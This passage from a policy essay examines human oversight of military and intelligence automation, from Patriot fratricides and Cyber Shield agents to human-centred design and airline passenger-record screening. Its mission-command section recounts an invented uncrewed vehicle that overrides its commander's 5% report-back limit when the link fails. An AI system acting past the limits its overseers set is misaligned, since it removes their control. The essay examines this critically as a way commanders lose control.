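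Strictly speaking, this crew was in the loop, because they chose to launch. On 2 April, human-on-the-loop supervision failed when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, in *Army of None* (2018), the system was in auto-fire mode but its launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution to keep the option of firing open, and the system fired at once, leaving no time to intervene.

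In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It described a largely automatic operating protocol and operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. The Board thought this protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few real threats, even a very small misclassification rate was likely to make a friendly aircraft appear as a missile on some crew's screen.

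The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More involvement alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down was already fully involved. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the shootings, recalled that the general in charge of air-defence training had asked how to keep crews vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom and one minute of panic. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had written that people cannot stay vigilant for long when little happens.

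### Command instead of live supervision

If people are bad at stepping in at the last second, they might do better to set the machine's goals and limits beforehand. Hepworth and three colleagues make this case, proposing "meaningful human command" in place of control. They define control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that it assumes a rather simple machine and a micromanaging human, needs a dependable radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and gives up much of the speed that autonomy was meant to provide.

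This approach follows mission command, which many Western armies say they follow. A commander states a mission's purpose, desired outcome and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, and give the example of a fictional uncrewed vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one, puts concealment above speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

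A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour without instructions, and the commander approves when the vehicle is already partway along it.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, the kind one would hope for from a human subordinate. It also shows how a commander can lose control. The commander wanted a say at the 5% limit, but the vehicle overrode the limit because it could not reach the commander. For an ambulance this is probably right, since stopping in the woods could kill the patient. For an armed vehicle, the safer rule would usually be to hold fire when the link fails. Whoever writes the order has to choose between these two rules before anyone knows where the link will fail.

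The story is invented, so it cannot show that a real machine would interpret an order this sensibly. A human subordinate can ask what the commander meant, fears punishment, and has usually served with the commander for some time. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They would rely instead on pre-mission certification, joint training and a record of what the machine did.

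Annett and Giordano are more worried by the same shift. As autonomy increases, they argue, people's authority moves to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, where it is spread over so many people that it is hard to say who was responsible for a particular act. Hepworth and colleagues reply, in effect, that a military unit already has ways of holding people to account for delegated decisions. They are right that delegation need not remove responsibility, but the Patriot's classification criteria were also limits that people had set in advance, and no one at the battery could see that they were too broad for Iraq.

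Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient. They want fixed intervention points, compulsory reviews and human approval whenever an operation crosses a set escalation threshold. In effect, the person would usually be on the loop but would be in the loop at the most important moments. They would require deeper human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short, which leaves a gap when both conditions hold, as when an object approaches a Patriot battery at night.

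### Cyber defence at machine speed

Britain is planning command of this kind for its computer networks. In 2021, GCHQ promised that people would review AI's conclusions, but it made an exception for cyber defence. In a lecture on 27 May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for a national capability that would build AI agents into "machine speed cyber defence", according to the text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported that the government wants the system, called Cyber Shield, running within five years, and that it is to cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services.

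The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, gave more detail in July. "Red" agents would probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention, but would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the July plan had no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains that the agents would start by identifying threats and progress towards automatic repair later. That order is sensible because it gives owners time to see how often the agents are wrong before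 the agents can change anything.

The argument for autonomy is strong here. The NCSC says AI can already cut the time an attacker needs for reconnaissance and finding weaknesses from weeks to minutes. A person could still approve one response in a few minutes, but not thousands of responses across a country's hospitals and power stations.

More importantly, the defender can often undo what the agent did, whereas no one can undo a missile strike on an aircraft. If the agent blocks a harmless website, an administrator can unblock it. If it isolates a clean file, as a Canadian agency's software does automatically with suspected malware, someone can restore it. The supervisor therefore only has to catch a mistake before its consequences become serious, which may allow an afternoon instead of seconds.

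However, whether an action is reversible depends on what it affects. A blocked connection can be restored in a moment, but if it carried test results to an operating theatre, the patient may already have come to harm. An automatic repair that crashes the controls of a water plant could cause damage that reinstalling the old software would not fix. An agency therefore needs to know how long an error can last before it does harm, and whether someone would notice it in that time. It also needs a way to undo the action, tested in advance, since a supervisor who discovers during an outage that nobody saved the old settings has no real way to correct the error. A reasonable rule would let agents block and isolate by themselves where a mistake would do little harm, and require approval for changes to equipment on which lives depend.

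Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in the centre's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. Chismon quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another, but a defender has to keep the server running and answer to the people who depend on it.

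### Whether a slower side must lose

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that if an adversary lets its machines observe, decide and act without human approval, its cycle will be orders of magnitude faster than that of a side that waits for people. Human review then becomes a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard. The article limits this claim to decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome.

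Some attacks do leave very little time to respond. An incoming missile gives the defender seconds, or a minute or so, and malware spreading through a network may give less. The opponent sets the pace, and people who try to be careful may die if they respond too late. The Tornado case does not refute this, because a Patriot crew that waited to see what a real anti-radiation missile would do next might not have survived.

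But the class is much smaller than the enthusiasm for speed suggests. A fixed building will still be there in an hour. When software has marked a person as a militant from months of phone records, there is time to check for longer than 20 seconds, and the haste reported in the Lavender case came from the number of targets that commanders wanted. The attacker largely chooses the pace of an air campaign, including the American one against Iran. A mobile launcher falls in between. It may drive off within the hour, so a day-long review is useless, but a ten-minute review may be possible unless the launcher is about to fire.

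Approval is also often not the slowest step. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in a British government trial of advanced AI models in cyber defence, the findings still had to wait for patches. In SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026), Michael Adjei of the security firm Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching will keep cyber defence from reaching machine speed in practice. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, another security firm, added that organisations mostly suffer breaches because of failures in process and configuration. If a repair takes three weeks, removing a two-minute approval would save almost no time and would remove the human check.

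In July the NCSC said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks across a complete intrusion in real-world systems, but by November it was warning, in *Cyber chief*, of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That warning is a good reason to prepare automatic defences for networks now, but it has no bearing on how long an officer should spend checking a name on a target list.

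Even when time is short, a state can gain some by detecting threats earlier, keeping friendly aircraft away from its batteries, and narrowing the criteria under which a machine may fire. It can also decide that some mistakes are bad enough to justify the risk of acting slowly. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes American policy on nuclear weapons, which forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision to begin or end their use. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes, and if the warning were true, speed would matter more than in almost any other decision. The policy still requires human involvement because the warning might be false and a launch could not be reversed.

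## Human-centred design, and how it differs from putting a person in the loop

An officer who must approve a strike, or who can veto one, may still have a poorly designed screen, too many cases and no practice with the difficult ones. Human-centred design tackles these problems by fitting the whole job, not only the software, to the people who do it. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide for non-specialists from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the idea as making technology work for people instead of making people work in ways that put technology first.

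### The process in the international standard

The usual reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed as current in 2025. A brief online summary, driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, lists four activities: understanding the context of use, specifying what users require, producing a design, and evaluating it against those requirements.

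Suppose a team is building the screen on which imagery analysts check vehicles that software has labelled as launchers. The team spends some night shifts with the analysts and finds that they have about two minutes per vehicle and often have to answer the telephone halfway through. It then writes a requirement that an analyst who is interrupted once should still reject the label on nine out of ten crane lorries within two minutes. This requirement is useful because a design can fail it, which is hardly true of "the screen should be intuitive". The team's design puts the original photograph next to the label, with last month's pictures of the same depot underneath. Analysts then try it on a real shift that includes some vehicles whose identity the team already knows. If they reject the label on only six crane lorries in ten, the team changes the design, or concludes that two minutes is too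 short and asks for more staff.

Userfocus, a usability consultancy, lists the appropriate allocation of function among the principles of ISO 13407, the predecessor of this standard. This means deciding which tasks should go to people and which to the machine. Before designing the approval screen, the team should therefore ask whether a person ought to approve each output.

The ISO standard covers all interactive systems, including vending machines and websites, but does not address health or safety in detail. A team could follow every step of the standard when building a targeting tool and still not work out how many civilians the tool's errors might kill.

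A tool can also be pleasant to use and bad for its user's judgement. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), human-factors researcher Myke Cohen points to substantial evidence that making an AI system more transparent can raise users' trust without improving their decisions. Engineers at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the American government, addressed this danger in their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. One of their examples is a targeting system that tells its user it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. The notice makes the product look worse, but it helps the user judge when to rely on it.

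### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that good design can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control, and that people perform better when it does. He therefore measures the two on separate axes, rejecting the assumption that one must fall as the other rises. On the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, by contrast, the person loses authority at each step as the computer gains it.

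An analyst with 100,000 satellite photographs to search, for example, could open them one by one. The analyst would have full control and no automation, but would see very few of the photographs. Software that searches them all and returns a list, without showing what it looked for or left out, provides high automation and little control. If the same software let the analyst choose the types of vehicle, look at photographs that fell just below the threshold for inclusion, correct a label and run the search again, it would be just as automated but give the analyst far more control over the result.

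Shneiderman accepts that some situations need full computer control or full human control, but warns against an excess of either. McDermott and colleagues mention a system with full computer control, Auto-GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Chevrons appear beforehand on either side of the pilot's head-up display, so the pilot knows the aircraft is about to pull up, even though nobody has to approve it.

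To keep it clear who is responsible, Shneiderman also offers designers alternatives to the image of AI as a teammate. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) explains several of these, including the "supertool", which amplifies what its user intends, and the "control centre", from which people oversee automated systems. The CIA's AI "coworkers" are closer to the image Shneiderman wants to replace, because calling AI a coworker implies that it can share the blame.

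The two axes remove the trade-off for a task as a whole, but not for a single action. A missile launch either requires an officer's approval or it does not. Shneiderman also counts setting goals and limits in advance as human control, but those limits may be wrong, as the Patriot's classification criteria were in 2003. A designer who claims high human control should be able to name the people who can change a result and show that they can do so before it takes effect.

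### A method or a slogan

An agency can call a tool human-centred without doing any of this work. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit. Its title, modelled on "greenwashing", means using language that puts a system in the best possible light while leaving out uncomfortable facts.

Wilson and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, sensor readings travel to a controller and instructions travel back to the robot's moving parts, so a person on that circuit is in a loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that software that produces decisions has no such circuit. In everyday use, a colleague who is "in the loop" receives information and normally doesn't act on it. A reader may imagine that a person is in command when that person only gets copies of the messages.

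Wilson and colleagues also criticise Shneiderman's phrase "computers in the loop", which was meant to put people back at the centre. They object that it keeps the misleading image of a loop and hides the many ways people and machines can combine. They would rather know who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. The same questions are useful for testing a claim that a system is "human-centred", because an agency that has observed its users and tested its designs will be able to answer them.

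### Learning how analysts judge

Dstl's researchers kept being asked to automate parts of analysts' work and then to show that the AI had helped, which proved difficult. They decided to study the work itself first. They watched intelligence experts using old systems and new AI, spoke to people at every level and to analysts outside defence, and read widely about decision-making.

Watching experts is useful because they cannot always put what they know into words. Dstl draws on naturalistic decision-making, the study of how people decide under pressure outside the laboratory, where goals shift and each decision affects the next. One branch studies people such as firefighters and surgeons in emergencies. An experienced firefighter recognises a fire as similar to an earlier one, imagines doing what worked then, and considers how it might turn out this time. A tool for such an expert might show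 earlier depots that resembled the one in the photograph and point out the differences. A table of options with percentage scores would support a kind of reasoning that these experts seldom use.

There is a serious case against relying so much on experts' intuition. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that experts' predictions were wrong more often than statistical ones. Dstl replies that such research usually concerned questions with known right answers, which military decisions often lack. But the lack of known answers is also a reason to distrust intuition. A firefighter sees within minutes whether the floor held, and so learns which hunches to trust. An analyst who judges what a foreign government intends may never find out, so years of experience may have made the analyst more confident but no more accurate. It therefore makes sense to support recognition where analysts do get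 feedback, for example when a later photograph shows the vehicle without its netting, and to put more effort into checking and challenge where they do not.

Designers can learn more through cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for identifying the critical decisions in a job, the cues people rely on and what makes the decisions hard. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021), in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, used it with experienced analysts in British defence intelligence. In video interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, each analyst described a memorable task from start to finish, including what they had done and considered. A researcher sorted their remarks into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst then checked. The team interviewed seven people but left out one whose role was too different.

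The remaining six worked on different subjects but described much the same stages, which overlap and need not come in order. The table's right-hand column gives an example of the help Hepenstal and colleagues suggest for each stage.

| Stage | What the analyst does | What a tool could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Notices that something needs analysis | An alert about an unusual pattern, with what is normal for comparison |
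| Recognising the requirement | Works out what the customer needs to know | Similar past reports, with the reasons for the match |
| Intuition | Fills the gaps with a provisional story | A prediction, with its reasoning, sources and missing information |
| Lines of inquiry | Follows leads and looks for contradictions | Suggested leads that the analyst can inspect and change |
| Insight | Tests whether the finding stands up | Arguments against the analyst's hypothesis |
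| Claim | Writes up the judgement and its caveats | A suitable report format, with alternatives |

One analyst compared the job to that of a family doctor, who decides whether something is fine or needs further investigation. Analysts learn this skill by reading many ordinary reports and defending their conclusions to colleagues. If software reads the reports and passes on only the unusual ones, new analysts lose that practice. Hepenstal and colleagues therefore want tools to help people develop expertise as well as use it, which is why the alert in the first row includes what is normal. This might partly address Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never done the work by hand, although the study did not test whether anyone learns from such alerts.

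Designers can learn from six interviews what to ask about, but not how often analysts make mistakes. The analysts also chose memorable tasks, so the study may miss problems that arise in routine work. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. Their interview guide covers failures more directly, with questions about a time when the expert missed something important because it did not stand out, and about conditions in which the present system tends to be unreliable.

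### Choosing which judgements to support

McDermott and colleagues warn designers against automating something merely because they can, and against leaving people whatever the technology cannot do. Bainbridge had criticised the second practice in industrial plants 35 years earlier. To avoid both, someone has to decide which judgements would benefit from help.

Dstl borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that more information can settle, such as where the launcher is. A mystery depends on human behaviour and may have no definite answer yet, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Software that searches, counts and compares suits puzzles well. For a mystery, it may help more by finding evidence against the analyst's preferred theory than by proposing one.

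Developers may choose whatever is easiest to build. Dstl currently finds it easier to design AI for structured methods than for analysts' intuition. The people who pay for software also do not always understand the process it will replace. For example, a manager might order a tool that writes summaries faster when analysts mainly struggle to work out what the customer wants to know.

### Showing sources and doubt

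McDermott and colleagues want users to see the sources behind a recommendation, how certain those sources are and how current the information is. They also want the software to disclose any information it did not consider. This disclosure is especially valuable in intelligence work, because a reviewer who sees only the evidence for a launcher may not think to ask about an intercepted call the software left out.

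A confidence score by itself can mislead. In Small Wars Journal, Cohen considers how people would react to software that is "90% confident". An airport security officer might think this too low to let a bag through without a hand search, while a clinician might find the same figure implausibly high for a diagnosis. Their reactions differ because errors have different consequences in their work and they expect different amounts of uncertainty. For the analyst looking at the depot, "90% launcher" would be more useful with a note that the software has been given few images of vehicles under netting.

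Ministers are much further from the software than analysts are. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to explain AI-derived intelligence to ministers and senior officials. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a simulated election-security problem and received invented results from a plausible AI system.

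The officials examined these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to identify its cause. They would have used the results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide.

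Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information at each stage on its way to the minister. The analyst would see details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce them to two measures, the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine these into one confidence rating. That rating would help determine which standard probability terms the assessment uses. The minister would read a plain judgement, with technical details on request and an optional expert briefing just before an important meeting. The analyst would remain responsible for allowing for the model's weaknesses.

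This suits a reader who has ten minutes, but it leaves out information that may matter. A minister who reads that the vehicle is "likely" to be a launcher cannot tell where the doubt comes from. Another satellite pass may settle the question if the photograph is blurred, but it may only repeat the mistake if the software was not trained on this type of lorry. The analyst should explain the reason for the doubt whenever it would affect what the minister does next.

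The exercise is also weak evidence of how officials would behave in a crisis. They knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, and the study excluded tactical decisions, which people usually have the least time to make.

### Testing outside the laboratory

Dstl began with conventional experiments. Its researchers could measure whether analysts reached the right answer and how fast, what they talked about, their heart rates, and how demanding they found the task. The results were less helpful than the researchers had hoped. Few people in the military are free to take part in controlled tests, so there may not be enough data for statistical significance. Nobody could say what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently, and often nobody knew the right answer.

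The guide compares this to sailing to a secret beach by following a set of clues. The boss tells the sailor that he or she has landed in the wrong place and recommends more sleep, better glasses and watching the weather, but the sailor still does not know where the right beach is. Likewise, a list of analysts' biases is of limited use to people who cannot tell how much those biases distorted the analysts' conclusions.

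Dstl now also tests tools "in the wild", with real users and messy problems, then revises and retests them. It recommends using NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding people find their work, before the AI is introduced and at intervals afterwards. Evaluators have to reassure analysts that their performance is not under review. Even then, bored users may not report their experience accurately. Dstl also expects analysts to lose some of the time AI saves, because they will have to work out how it reached its answers.

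Field trials can show whether analysts use a tool and where it gets in their way. They are a poor guide to whether it makes analysts more accurate, because a lighter workload may mean that analysts have stopped checking the tool's output. Evaluators therefore also need some cases with known answers, such as old assessments that later events have confirmed or refuted. Controlled experiments, including tests of explanations and other design features, can help measure the effect on accuracy.

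Cohen notes that realistic trials with people are expensive and often lag far behind new models. He suggests identifying how much a model must improve before it is likely to change people's decisions, and concentrating the trials there. This would save money, but an agency could easily set the threshold wrongly, since a small technical change might alter how much users trust the software.

### A moment of approval and a whole system

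Human-in-the-loop control governs the moment of approval, whereas human-centred design applies to the whole system, including the parts that run without approval and staffing decisions made long before.

Canada's signals intelligence agency offers one example of apparently good design with an approval step and another without one. Communications Security Establishment Canada's (CSE) AI strategy describes how software translates foreign messages so that analysts can search and browse material they could not otherwise read. A CSE linguist vets a translation before anyone uses it for a report or a decision. Linguists therefore spend their time on messages that somebody wants to use, and they can check each translation against the original text, which the software did not produce.

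CSE's malware tool works without prior approval. It detects previously unseen malware on government networks and quarantines it for later analysis. Because CSE cannot practically examine every suspicious file by hand, it also compares the tool's results with those of commercial antivirus software. If the antivirus software later flags a file that CSE's tool already caught, CSE counts this as confirmation and can use the case to improve the tool. The comparison is less informative about false positives, because a file that the antivirus software never flags may be harmless or may be custom-made malware that ordinary products cannot recognise.

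| | Design fits the people and the task | Design does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each output** | CSE linguists vet translations before anyone relies on them | Officers reportedly spend about 20 seconds on each Lavender target |
| **Nobody approves each output** | CSE software quarantines suspected malware, which analysts can examine later | A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode shoots down an American F/A-18 in 2003 |

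The left-hand column is provisional because CSE has not published the linguists' workload or how long a harmless file typically stays in quarantine. If each linguist had to vet a thousand translations a day, the first example would move to the right-hand column even if the approval rule stayed the same. The rule also doesn't help when the software translates a message so badly that it never turns up in an analyst's search.

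CSE's strategy places the two ideas under separate ethical principles. Under "human-centred", CSE promises to balance technological guidance with human judgement and to ensure that its workforce is adaptive. The "accountable" principle puts a human in the loop by requiring a subject expert to validate AI outputs that support decisions. Elsewhere in the strategy, the expert's responsibility applies only "wherever appropriate".

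The human-centred principle is the vaguer of the two. Asking the workforce to be adaptive also comes close to reversing Dstl's definition, because the people have to adjust. CSE makes a more useful design commitment in its discussion of data, one that an inspector could check at an analyst's desk. CSE insists that analysts must always know whether an algorithm generated what they are examining and be able to trace any additions to their source.

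### Whose needs count

Designers usually take "human" to mean the user, but security work involves several people with different needs. The analyst may want half an hour and the raw intelligence, while the commander wants an answer in two minutes. Someone whose phone records happen to resemble a militant's will never use the system, but needs a reviewer to find the innocent explanation.

Dstl advises designers to identify everyone with a stake in a system and look for conflicts between them. At a minimum, it asks for feedback from the people who commission, use and design the software, which leaves out the people the agency watches or targets. An agency can't realistically consult suspects, but their absence affects what counts as a good result. For example, an officer and a commander might both rate highly a screen that let the officer approve a strike with one tap, because it would reduce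 the officer's workload and give the commander more strikes.

Lawyers or specialists in civilian harm could represent the missing people, provided that they can set requirements and reject a design that does not meet them. It would also help if analysts knew the data better. Dstl gives the example of crime records, which depend partly on whether a police officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning. An analyst who knows this will be more careful about a high risk score for someone from a heavily policed district, so a design that explains it benefits both the analyst and the suspect.

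When the interests of a system's users conflict with those of the people it affects, designers cannot use the design process to decide whose should prevail. They can learn from observing users that a commander wants faster strikes, but not how much risk to civilians is acceptable in return. Governments have to settle that question through law and policy, and designers should treat the answer as a requirement.

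### An excuse to drop review

People review poorly when they are tired and overloaded, and a design that respects human limits should not ask them to do what they do badly. An agency could use this principle of human-centred design to argue that the software should proceed without human review.

Some of the guidance from McDermott and colleagues supports this argument. They tell designers to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions, and the ability to direct or override a system is only one of their ten themes. But they also say that automation must not remove the operator from command, and that people must be able to stop or redirect it. Auto-GCAS shows why they might allow exceptions, since a pilot who is about to hit the ground has no time to consider a recommendation.

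The argument fails because the agency could improve bad review instead of dropping it, by hiring more reviewers, sending them fewer cases or giving them better evidence. Whether it can safely remove approval depends on whether people would notice errors and could still correct them. If CSE's tool quarantines a harmless file, somebody may notice that it is missing and an analyst can release it, but a mistaken killing cannot be undone. Before removing approval, an agency should therefore establish who will discover errors, how soon, and what they will still be able to put right. If it cannot, the change saves labour but is not human-centred in any useful sense.

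### Approval as part of the design

Human-in-the-loop control can also be seen as one part of human-centred design. Xu takes this view, placing people in or on the loop at the level of the individual system. Xu's other three levels are the organisation, the wider network of systems, and society, and Xu argues that problems at these levels can still cause a good individual system to fail. This helps explain why the same approval step might work in a well-staffed office and fail in one whose commander demands twice as many targets. However, Xu also writes of keeping "society-in-the-loop", which raises Wilson and colleagues' question about who exactly would be doing what.

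If human approval is only one design choice among many, a team can trade it for speed or argue that a better display has made it unnecessary. For decisions to kill or detain someone, a government therefore has good reason to require approval and leave designers to make it effective by improving the reviewer's screen, workload and training.

Supporters of a fixed rule can add that it is easier to audit. A log can show whether a named person approved each output and when, but no single entry can show that a system is human-centred. But there are ways to examine the design process. ISO's standard includes a checklist to support claims of conformance. According to the AI Standards Hub, a related standard, ISO 9241-220, provides a basis for rigorously assessing an organisation's ability to carry out human-centred processes. BSI, Britain's national standards body, lists a self-assessment guide.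 Hughes and colleagues found no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems within the British government, and they want a formal accreditation programme for AI in intelligence analysis.

An auditor could use these tools to confirm that a team had interviewed analysts, written requirements and run trials, but would still need the trial results to know whether analysts catch more crane lorries than before. An approval log has a similar weakness. If officers had logged a name and a time for each of Lavender's reported 37,000 targets, the log would satisfy a rule that required only approval, even if the entries were 20 seconds apart.

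## When there is too much data for people to review

When a collection is too large for people to read, software chooses which cases analysts see. Even an analyst with a well-designed screen and half an hour for each case can judge only those cases. The agency can then truthfully promise that a person reviews every flagged item, even though nobody has reviewed most of the software's decisions.

Triage software selects which records to flag for a human reviewer. A decision not to flag a record takes effect immediately and without review, because the record stays unread. A human is therefore in the loop only for flagged records. Nobody is on the loop for the rest either, since a supervisor cannot correct an omission without knowing about it.

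Omissions can harm suspects as well as hide threats. If software picks out three calls in which a man discusses buying a large amount of fertiliser, but leaves out forty in which he discusses his wheat, even a careful reviewer of the three calls might not learn that he is a farmer.

### An invented example: ten million records a day

A hypothetical agency collects ten million records a day, of which 100 are relevant. Its software finds 90% of the relevant records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. The other 10 relevant records never reach a reviewer.

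If each review takes five minutes, the day's work is

10,090 flags × 5 minutes ≈ 841 hours, or 120 analysts working seven hours each.

One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target. At that rate, the same work would take 56 hours, or a day's work for eight analysts. An agency with this workload and eight analysts can therefore spend only about 20 seconds on each flag if it promises to review every one the same day.

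An analyst who spends five minutes on each flag reviews 84 in a day. Only one flag in 112 is correct, so if the agency assigns flags at random, the analyst will see no correct flags on nearly half of working days. An analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

The software's overall accuracy does not show this. It classifies 99.9% of the records correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly.

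Even perfect reviewers would end the day with only 90 of the 100 relevant records, because they cannot recover the 10 that the software missed. Reviewers who wrongly dismissed one correct flag in ten would end it with 81. Missing 10 records does not necessarily mean missing 10 people, since someone whose message goes unflagged on Monday may send another on Tuesday. But if the software missed Monday's message because it cannot handle the person's dialect, it will probably miss Tuesday's too.

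### What moving the threshold does

The table continues the invented example with a stricter and a looser threshold on either side of the original setting.

| Threshold | Relevant records found | Other records wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Correct flags | Analysts needed at five minutes a flag | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 1,070 | 6.5% | 13 | 30 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | 120 | 10 |
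| Loose | 97% | 0.5% | 50,097 | 0.2% | 596 | 3 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 20 more relevant records and requires 107 more analysts, or about five per extra record. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds only seven more relevant records and requires another 476 analysts, or 68 per extra record. Whether the extra analysts are justified depends on how much harm a missed record could do.

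Better software would improve every row. If it halved the false flags at the middle setting, 61 analysts could do the work. But more data would increase the workload. If the invented agency's intake tripled while the number of relevant records stayed at 100, it would need 358 analysts. To keep the workload unchanged, the software's false-flag rate would have to fall to a third of its original level.

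### Air passengers in Europe

European governments have run triage of this kind on air passengers for years, and they publish some of the results. A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's booking file, with the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, and payment and baggage information. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state for all flights into and out of the EU. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU.

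The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to a staff review by the European Commission (2020). The unit's software compares them with police databases of wanted people and objects. It also looks for patterns, which the directive calls pre-determined criteria, to find offenders the police do not yet know. A passenger might match a pattern by booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, taking a needlessly long and expensive route, or carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the trip.

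When the software reports a match, a member of staff must review it individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or customs. The reviewer may find, for example, that the passenger only shares a name with someone on a watch list. The police and customs may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects someone.

### What the Court required in 2022

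The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly (*Ligue des droits humains*, 2022).

The Court acknowledged that the software produced many false positives and could also produce false negatives. It held that the system was still suitable because it had already identified passengers who presented a risk. Given the number of false positives, however, the system's suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human verification works properly. Reviewers can remove a false match, but they cannot add a passenger the software missed.

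The Court was unusually specific about what the review should involve. Reviewers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software has discriminated. They must hold back any match that does not raise reasonable suspicion. The unit must document its reviews and have the staff and equipment to do them. Where appropriate, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. These rules cover much of what meaningful review requires, although the Court set no minimum time for a review.

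The Court of Justice also ruled that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court reasoned that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had reported a match. The individual review could then become redundant, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court.

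Software that retrained itself every night on the previous day's arrests would clearly break this rule. The Court's wording does not obviously cover a model that engineers trained once, tested and then froze, because that model does not change its own criteria. But a reviewer may understand its matches no better than those of a system that keeps learning, so the Court's reasons apply to it too. A unit could avoid the problem by using machine learning only to suggest patterns, which officers would then test and write down as fixed rules. The ruling concerns the advance screening of passengers, so it does not settle what software an agency may use to sort satellite photographs.

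### Matches before and after review

The Court, relying on European Commission figures, said that at least five in six matches proved incorrect on review in 2018 and 2019. The Commission's rounded percentages imply 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019, so the Court's figure is slightly too high for 2019.

Germany publishes more detail because members of parliament from the Left party keep asking for it. The federal government's latest answer, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), reports 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Comparing passenger data with databases produced 242,427 cases, and checking it against patterns produced 4,615. Staff reviewed all of these cases and passed on 100,406. The figures for 2024 come from the previous answer, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland*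 (Bundesregierung, 2025).

| | EU, 2018 | EU, 2019 | Germany, 2024 | Germany, 2025 |
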